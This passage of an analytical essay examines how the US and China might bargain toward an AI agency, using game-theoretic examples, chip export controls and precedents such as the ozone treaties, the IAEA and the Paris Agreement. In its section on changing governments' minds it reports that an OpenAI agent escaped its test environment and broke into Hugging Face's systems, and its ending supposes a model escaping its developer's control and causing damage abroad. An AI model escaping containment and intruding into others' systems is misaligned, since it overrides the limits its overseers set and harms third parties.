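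The manoeuvre worked because the two largest markets had already agreed with each other. If Washington and Beijing agreed on an AI agency, they could probably use a similar one on other countries, for example by reserving advanced chips and models for those that accepted the agency's rules. No third party could do the same to both of them. Either could try it on the other, but each would expect retaliation, because China can withhold critical minerals and the United States can withhold chips.

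Steinberg thought Washington and Brussels could not repeat this method, because their many later trade agreements guaranteed access to their markets outside the WTO. Developing countries had meanwhile learned to bundle their own demands, which stopped richer countries from winning over coalition members one at a time with concessions. Linkage can therefore unite opponents as well as win them over. Goldstein and Sykes argue that the all-or-nothing package and the consensus rule later helped erode American support for the WTO, even though the United States had been among the governments that insisted on the package.

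### What stays in force, and what comes to a vote last

The sanctions that the UN imposed on Iraq in 1990 show how much depends on whether an existing agreement continues by default. Hovi and Sprinz point out that any permanent member of the Security Council could have blocked the sanctions at the start. Once the sanctions were in force, they continued until the Council lifted them. Any permanent member could block that too, so the outcome now depended on the government that most favored the sanctions rather than the one that least favored them.

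The US–China trade truce, by contrast, lapses unless both governments renew it, and in November they extended it by only two months. If an AI agency's mandate also expired regularly, the less enthusiastic government could end the agency at each expiry by refusing to renew. But that government might refuse to sign a mandate without an expiry date.

The default also affects which of two new proposals wins. Hovi and Sprinz give an example in which two parties prefer either proposal to the status quo but disagree about which is better. Figures from the five-item table fit their example. A proposes alerts, testing methods and inspection, which would give A 8 and B 2. B proposes only alerts and testing methods, which would give A 3 and B 4. A proposal needs the consent of both parties, and they vote on each proposal once. If neither proposal passes, each party gets 0.

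- **A's proposal comes first.** B rejects it, because B knows that A will then accept B's proposal instead of ending up with nothing. The less ambitious proposal passes.
- **B's proposal comes first.** A rejects it. B now has to choose between 2 and 0, and accepts A's proposal. The more ambitious one passes.

The parties, their preferences and the unanimity rule are the same in both cases. Each party wants its own proposal to come last, so they would probably argue about the agenda before they argued about inspection. B could also bluff by announcing that it would never accept inspectors. A would be giving up a certain 3 for a chance of 8, so it should take the risk only if it thought B was more than 37.5% likely to accept.

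Washington and Beijing don't hold formal votes of this kind, so the nearest equivalent might be the draft still under discussion as a summit is about to end. A government that rejects a modest draft on the last afternoon is betting that the other would rather sign something stronger than leave without an agreement.

This bet becomes worse once the governments have a small agreement to fall back on. Suppose A and B already exchange alerts, which are worth 2 to each. If B rejects everything else, it keeps that 2, which is all it would get from A's whole proposal, so it has no reason to accept inspection even when A's proposal comes last. The incident channel that the two governments agreed to in September could have this effect in future talks. It makes failure less dangerous, so it may also make the less willing government harder to persuade.

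### Chips, tariffs and AI in 2026

The most obvious thing to trade is Chinese access to chips. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. But *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the United States kept its advanced chips out of the trade talks to protect its technological lead.

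Export controls are already part of the bargaining. China extended its side of the trade truce to 10 January 2027 by continuing to suspend a 24% tariff, some controls on critical minerals, special port fees and measures against several American companies (AsiaOne, *China extends US trade truce by 2 months*, 2026). The United States also extended its suspension of several measures, including one that would have applied its export controls to affiliates of companies it had already listed (Ma, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, 2026). Each government can restore what it has suspended, which may be why they can sustain the exchange despite their distrust.

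A week later, on 16 November, Washington tightened its chip controls. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes two main changes. Suppliers now need a licence for data centres anywhere in the world that serve companies headquartered in China, if the computing power exceeds 12 million units. An H100 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports.

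Beijing objected the next day. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the restrictions economic coercion and said they went against what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted but also asked for consultation, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports.

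Two days later, Trump and Xi nevertheless reached the understanding on military AI that Bessent described. China didn't publicly make the understanding depend on chips, and the United States didn't offer chips in return. AsiaOne reports that Bessent said afterwards that competition over AI would not affect it. Keeping the subjects separate probably protected this small agreement from the larger dispute, but it also meant that neither country was attempting the kind of trade that could produce inspections.

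#### What the two governments could exchange

Washington may not win many concessions from Beijing by offering the chips it is willing to sell. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the most advanced chip they can get with a licence, because they were trying to develop their own chips. Beijing would presumably value the best American chips more, but Washington thinks it would lose the most by selling those.

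If A lost 6 instead of 2 from technology access, the package of inspection and technology would leave A with a net loss of 1 and B with a gain of 3. B could still save the deal by giving A something worth between 1 and 3, perhaps minerals. If A lost 9 from technology access, its net loss would be 4, and B's gain of 3 would be too small to cover it.

Rented computing power might be easier to trade than chips. A Chinese company that uses a data centre in Malaysia doesn't own the hardware, so Washington could cut off access if Beijing broke the deal. The new rule gives existing data centres 90 days, until at least mid-February, to obtain a licence. The two governments could, for example, agree that Washington would license certain data centres and that inspectors from both countries would monitor large training runs there. China would not have to admit inspectors to its own territory, but they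 would therefore learn nothing about what happened inside China.

Neither government appears to have proposed this, and Beijing would have good reason to be wary. If China makes a concession each time Washington lifts a restriction, Washington has an incentive to invent more restrictions. Chinese experts whom Ma cites have urged the United States to stop using new restrictions as leverage. Making a concession to get a restriction lifted also feels different from making the same concession in return for new help.

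Chinese conditions for the talks suggest another kind of linkage, between issues within AI. In late August, Yuyuantantian, a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster, published terms for "substantive" discussions, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The United States would have to prove that its companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. The participants would also have to agree on how to distinguish real security threats from technological competition. If Washington accepted that, Beijing could use the AI talks to challenge the security reasons for the chip controls. The account often signals official thinking, but the two governments agreed to a channel and a dialogue a few weeks later without any public sign that the United States had met these terms.

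Tariffs are easier to divide into stages than chips, and the same officials negotiate them. But American courts have struck down the tariffs Trump imposed under emergency powers, and his administration plans to replace them under another law. China's tariff commission said it would watch what Washington did next and adjust its own tariffs in response. Officials may also not want to make the unfinished package of tariff cuts depend on AI.

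More fundamentally, bundling helps only if at least one party badly wants the item that the other refuses. In the invented example, A values inspection enough to give up technology for it. In 2026 neither government was asking for inspectors. If both expect to lose from inspection, adding it to the deal lowers the joint total, as limits on development do in the example, and concessions on chips or tariffs cannot make it worth including.

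### Whether both fear a race

Both governments could become willing to accept a more ambitious agreement if they came to think that an unrestrained race would be worse than almost any agreement. Suppose that limits on development, worth −4 to A and 1 to B, would also spare each of them a harm of 5. The limits would then be worth 1 to A and 6 to B, so both would accept them without any payment or a trade on another issue.

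The fear has to outweigh each side's hope of winning. Suppose the winner of a race gets 10 and the loser gets nothing, while an agreement gives each 5. If each government puts its own chance of winning at 60%, it expects 6 from racing and refuses the agreement. The two estimates can't both be right, because they add up to more than 100%, but each government may sincerely believe its own.

Suppose there is also some chance that the race ends in a disaster and neither side gets anything. The table shows how likely a disaster has to be before both sides prefer the agreement.

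| Each side's estimate of its own chance of winning if there is no disaster | Chance of disaster above which both prefer an agreement |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 17% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 90% | 44% |

If a disaster would be worse than losing, as many people who worry about AI think, smaller chances would be enough. But a government that regards defeat by its rival as a disaster in itself would also see danger in an agreement that the rival might break.

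US officials mostly talk as though they expect to win. Bessent said China's own chips were probably many years behind. In September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI as it was, and added that this was also China's position. Roytburg reports that he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department).

Beijing's expectations are harder to infer. Xi's calls for human control over AI could reflect fear of a race or a desire to look responsible. If Bessent is right about why China has ordered so few H200s, Beijing is giving up computing power now to depend less on the United States later. A government that expected to lose the race in the next year or two probably wouldn't do that, though it might if it thought Washington would cut off the supply anyway.

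China has also improved its position in case the talks fail. In July 2026 it launched the World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, according to Roytburg. The organisation includes no major Western democracy and could not prevent a race with the United States. But it gives Beijing another place to promote its rules and technology, so China would not be entirely on its own if negotiations with Washington failed.

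Whether the two governments think they would be worse off without an agreement therefore seems to depend on which danger it addresses. Neither can gain anything from an AI accident that the other mistakes for an attack, and they agreed fairly quickly on a channel for warnings. A limit on development would remove both the risk and the chance of winning, and neither government has shown that it fears the risk more than it wants to win. A serious accident might change that for both governments at once, or it might convince each that the other must not win.

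## Whether an agency founded on a minimal mandate grows

Underdal's law predicts what governments will accept when they found an institution, but they may accept more ten years later. They could then give inspectors to an agency that began by passing on incident alerts. The case for starting small is that the less willing government has little reason to refuse, and that working together may produce the evidence and contacts that later change its mind.

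Dario Amodei proposed something like this to the UN Security Council in September 2026. Roytburg reports that Amodei wanted governments to begin with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. The US and China have started with alerts, which he put last.

### Why existing rules are hard to remove

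A small agency could also keep what it gained. The government that likes a rule least can block its adoption, but once the rule is in force, the government that likes it most can block its removal if removal takes consensus.

Hovi and Sprinz illustrate this with the convention on trade in endangered species (CITES). Its members need a two-thirds majority to ban trade in a species or to lift a ban. Suppose 150 countries vote and 70 of them want a ban. They are 30 votes short of adopting one, but they can keep a ban that already exists, because its opponents have only 80 of the 100 votes needed to lift it.

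The UN sanctions on Iraq worked similarly, since any permanent member of the Security Council could veto lifting them. France and Russia wanted to ease them in the late 1990s, but the Council lifted most of them only in 2003, after the American-led invasion. Neither body decides by strict consensus, which would let any member block a rule's repeal.

A third case from Hovi and Sprinz concerns powers that member governments had not voted on one by one. In the late 1980s the European Court of Justice made it easier for people to enforce their European rights in national courts, and the European Commission took similar steps. At a treaty conference in 1996–97, Britain proposed limiting governments' liability to serious and obvious breaches of European law, but the change needed unanimity and failed. The staff of an AI agency could gain influence in the same way, for example by reading "incident"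 broadly. Kratsios warned about this kind of drift, and a government aware of the European case may insist on a very narrow text.

Hovi and Sprinz note that the protection matters most where members cannot realistically withdraw. Iraq couldn't withdraw from the sanctions, and a country that leaves the European Union gives up a lot. In a two-member AI agency, a government that wanted to get rid of a rule could leave, as the United States left the INF Treaty, and it would lose little if the agency did little.

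### From the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol

The ozone treaties are the usual example of a regime that started small and grew. In March 1985, a conference of 36 countries in Vienna adopted the framework convention, and China attended as an observer. The convention required its members to cooperate on research, exchange information and take "appropriate" measures.

Some governments had wanted more, and a working group had been drafting a protocol on CFCs alongside the convention. But the two main camps each proposed what they had already done at home. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to restrict CFCs in spray cans. The European Community wanted to cap production capacity, and its companies had plenty of spare capacity. Each side would have accepted some controls, but there was no control that both would accept.

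The conference therefore adopted a separate resolution, reproduced in UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, Final Act* (1985). In it, the conference asked UNEP to reconvene the working group, urged governments to sponsor a workshop on the costs and effects of possible controls, and authorised another conference to adopt a protocol, "if possible in 1987". Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

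Two months after the Vienna conference, three British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2018) credits this discovery, together with the research on CFCs in the 1970s, with prompting governments to act. The discovery came too late to influence the convention, but it probably helped produce the protocol, though scientists did not firmly establish that CFCs caused the hole until after the protocol was signed. A lawsuit was also pressing the American government to regulate CFCs at home. American companies wanted any rules to bind their foreign competitors too, which helps explain why the industry supported global limits.

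It is less clear how much the convention itself contributed. It did not enter into force until 1988, and its members held their first conference in Helsinki in April 1989, a year and a half after the protocol was signed. The institution therefore did not grow by gradually winning its members' trust. The resolution seems to have mattered more, because it gave negotiators a draft and a date to work with when the science and the industry changed. An AI agency with a permanent staff but no instruction to draft anything would lack the most useful part of the Vienna arrangement.

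### How the IAEA gained its inspections

The IAEA's inspection powers grew much more slowly. The table shows the main steps.

| Date | What inspectors could check | Main reason governments accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 Statute | Projects that the agency assisted, and others that governments placed under its safeguards | The United States wanted to share civilian nuclear technology without spreading weapons |
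| 1961–1968 | The same, with detailed rules first for small reactors, then for large ones and fuel plants | The Soviet Union stopped opposing safeguards around 1963 |
| 1971 model for comprehensive agreements | All nuclear material in peaceful use in treaty members without nuclear weapons | Washington and Moscow both feared that more countries would get the bomb |
| 1997 Additional Protocol | Signs of undeclared work as well, using more information, wider access and environmental samples | Inspectors had missed Iraq's secret programme |

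Iraq had a comprehensive agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha to check the material it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council found a large secret effort to enrich uranium and design a weapon, some of it at Tuwaitha.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) first used authority it already had. In 1992 its board confirmed that it could request special inspections at undeclared sites, and in 1995 the board approved other measures that needed no new legal basis. Measures that did need one went into the voluntary Additional Protocol. This division resembles the one between adjustments and amendments under the Montreal Protocol.

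This history offers limited encouragement for a joint AI agency, because the IAEA's powers grew mostly over other countries. The comprehensive agreements bind only states without nuclear weapons, which is why the United States and the Soviet Union could agree on strict inspections. The United States and China chose which of their civilian facilities to offer for inspection, and both can keep inspectors away from anything they consider important to national security.

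An AI agency might grow in the same direction. The United States and China could find it easier to agree to inspect data centres in third countries than to admit inspectors to their own. Such inspections would help somewhat against misuse of AI, but they would leave out most of the laboratories that build the strongest systems, and the third countries might well refuse them.

### The argument from Paris

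The Paris Agreement on climate change was an attempt to build growth into a modest treaty. Each country writes its own pledge and has no legal obligation to achieve it, but must submit a new one every five years. Bodansky (2016), in *The Paris Climate Change Agreement*, argued that this limited approach was a firmer foundation than the more ambitious Kyoto Protocol, though he thought it was far too early to call it a success.

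Each new pledge is supposed to go further than the last. Bodansky considers this expectation of "progression" stronger than the rule against backsliding that some governments had proposed, which would have let a country repeat its previous pledge. A country can meet the expectation with a target that is stricter, broader or of a different type. The last option gives countries a good deal of discretion, because it is hard to show that a new type of target is weaker than the old one.

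The pledges governments brought to Paris were too small to meet the temperature goal of the Paris Agreement, as the parties acknowledged when they adopted it. Most parties also missed the February 2025 deadline for their latest pledges. The United States has left twice, so modest obligations did not keep the least willing large party in. But the agreement survived both withdrawals, whereas the Kyoto Protocol never recovered from the American refusal to ratify it.

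A Paris-style AI agreement might have each government publish the safety rules it applies to its own companies and strengthen them at fixed intervals. Washington could accept this more easily than a common standard. But a government that tightens its AI rules faster than its rival may think it is giving up its lead, whereas the main cost of cutting emissions by more than neighbouring countries is money.

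### When a weak agency stays weak

The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov is much more pessimistic about small starts. In *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics* (2020), he argues that governments sometimes create bodies deliberately left unable to make or carry out policy. One of his examples is the UN Forum on Forests, which governments set up in 2000 after repeatedly failing to agree on a forest treaty. Such bodies, he says, hide the fact that negotiations failed and let the public believe that somebody is dealing with the problem.

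If Dimitrov is right, a minimal AI agency could do harm by reducing the pressure for a better one. After a serious accident, a government could point to the agency and promise to consult it. The consensus requirement would then make the weak agency hard to strengthen, just as it makes strong rules hard to weaken. Hovi and Sprinz make the same point about the European court, where governments that could not reduce the court's powers could still block any increase.

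How much this matters depends on how much better a strong agency would be than a weak one. Suppose a weak agency is worth 2 a year and a strong one 10, and that without a weak agency there is a 10% chance each year that governments will found a strong one. The table gives the expected total value over ten years.

| Choice | Yearly chance of getting a strong agency | Total if a strong agency is worth 10 a year | Total if it is worth 100 a year |
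|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out for a strong agency | 10% | 35 | 349 |
| Accept a weak one, which helps | 15% | 57 | 475 |
| Accept a weak one, which makes no difference | 10% | 48 | 362 |
| Accept a weak one, which gets in the way | 5% | 36 | 214 |

In the third column, a weak agency is worth having even if it halves the chance of a strong one, but in the last column, founding it under that condition is a serious mistake. People who think AI could cause a catastrophe that only inspections or limits would prevent therefore have the most reason to worry about weak agencies, while those who mainly fear misunderstandings between governments can accept a hotline with fewer doubts.

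Early signs may distinguish the two kinds of institution. The Vienna conference ended with a draft, a group to work on it and a date. In September 2026, the United States and China set a date for their next exchange on AI but did not publish a plan to draft anything. If they still have no shared definition of an incident by late 2027, Dimitrov's explanation will look much more plausible.

### What changes a reluctant government's mind

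The histories so far suggest four possible causes. New science helped in the ozone case and with British policy on acid rain. Cheaper compliance probably mattered even more for ozone, since companies could sell substitutes. An incident led to the Additional Protocol. Domestic pressure affected the American position on CFCs. These causes tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which would have been enough alone.

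In 2026 the American government faced both incidents and domestic pressure. In July an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The White House was monitoring the case, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026).

Within days, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,171 signatories. They warned that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they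 asked only for the option of slowing down later, not for a pause now. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among the signatories, and their companies both endorsed the letter.

All this seems to have affected what governments discussed. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in mid-September that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the coming summit. ABC News also thought that warnings from AI executives had helped create the conditions for it.

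One American position may also have changed. In May, Bessent's stated aim was to keep powerful models from non-state actors, but by 20 September he was proposing an alert system (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The July breach was the kind of event that such a system would be useful for. But the two governments had already agreed to hold a dialogue when the breach happened, and Bessent may have wanted a channel all along.

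The signatories' own request had no publicly visible effect. SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026) reports that Trump still resisted a slowdown in September, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in November he still opposed regulation apart from undefined "minimum guardrails". Xi's calls for human control of AI did not noticeably change. The incidents and the letter may therefore have made Washington willing to accept more on alerts, but there is no good evidence that they made either government more willing to accept inspections or limits on development.

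Part of the reason may be that people drew different lessons from the Hugging Face breach, whereas Iraq's programme showed fairly clearly that inspectors needed to look beyond declared material. Hugging Face's head, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that the safeguards on closed American models had stopped his team from using them to defend itself. As Roytburg reports, the team used an open Chinese model instead, and Delangue concluded that open models make companies safer. An agency that restricted the release of model weights would make that defence harder. Pakistan's government warned the same meeting that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology.

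### Designing an agency that can grow

Founders can make it easier to act when a government changes its mind, though they cannot cause the change. Several measures might help.

**Scheduled reviews** force governments to return to a subject they might prefer to avoid, but not to agree on it. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty review it every five years by consensus, and the 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed final document. A review is more useful if someone is required to bring a draft.

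**Independent scientific assessment** could give both governments the same evidence. But the evidence about AI is mostly inside companies, and the people who test their models work for governments. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the American centre for AI testing, a supposedly independent part of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Beijing would have reason to discount findings from such a centre, and Washington would presumably say the same of Chinese testers. A joint panel could do better if it ran its own tests. The Vienna Convention requires a body that receives confidential information to combine it with other data before passing it on. An AI agency could do the same with incident reports, though with only two members it would be easy to guess whose incident it was.

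**Sunset clauses** are expiry dates like the one in the US–China trade truce. They make rules lapse unless renewed, but a government that would refuse permanent inspections might agree to them for two years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. That made the treaty more secure, but countries without nuclear weapons lost the chance to make a later renewal depend on disarmament.

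Founders could also let the restrictions on an agency expire instead of the agency itself. For example, inspections might begin in the third year unless both governments voted to postpone them, so either government could ensure that they began. The less willing government would know this when it signed, so this arrangement would mainly help if that government expected to become more willing or valued the delay.

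Optional protocols let some members go further than others, as the IAEA's did. Between the United States and China, a protocol would probably have to take effect only once both had ratified it, so that neither would be bound alone. The less willing country could still block the protocol, but the text would be ready if that country changed its position.

An agency can also begin with work that makes a larger mandate easier to adopt. In 1976 governments set up a group of scientific experts in Geneva to study how seismic stations could detect nuclear explosions. The group worked for about twenty years without a treaty to enforce, and the monitoring system of the 1996 nuclear test ban drew on its results. Washington and Beijing could support similar research on verifying AI agreements, which is close to the request in the employees' letter. But such research may not lead to a binding agreement.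 The test ban's monitoring stations work, but neither the United States nor China has ratified the treaty, and it has never entered into force.

### Slow treaties and fast technology

Even successful institutions may grow too slowly to keep up with AI, because some measured capabilities now double in months. The table shows how much a capability that doubled every four months would increase during some of the steps described so far.

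| Step | Time | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| From agreeing to hold US–China talks to announcing the alert channel, 2026 | 4 months | 2 times |
| A Montreal adjustment, from proposal to binding rule | 1 year | 8 times |
| From the Vienna Convention to the signing of the Montreal Protocol | 2½ years | 180 times |
| One round of Paris pledges | 5 years | 33,000 times |
| From the discovery of Iraq's programme to the Additional Protocol | 6 years | 260,000 times |

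The last two figures suggest that a government signing a treaty on AI can't know what the technology will be like at the first five-year review. The ozone negotiators couldn't know how the science would develop either, but the chemicals themselves stayed the same. Neither figure should be read as a forecast, since a trend this steep may not last, and a model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

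The first row is more encouraging, because two governments can act within months when they want little from each other and need no ratification. Inspections would take longer even with goodwill on both sides, since somebody has to develop the methods and train the inspectors. If the agency waited for a disaster before starting that work, companies might have stopped using the systems its inspectors were trained to inspect by the time they were ready.

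Governments could save time by deciding in advance what would happen after certain events. They might agree that if a model from either country escapes its developer's control and causes a set amount of damage abroad, inspectors from both countries may examine the laboratory that built it. Underdal's law still applies, since both governments must accept the agreement at the start. But the less willing government may accept it because it thinks the danger is exaggerated and so expects to give up almost nothing. After such an event, however, that government could deny that the model was its own or that it had escaped.
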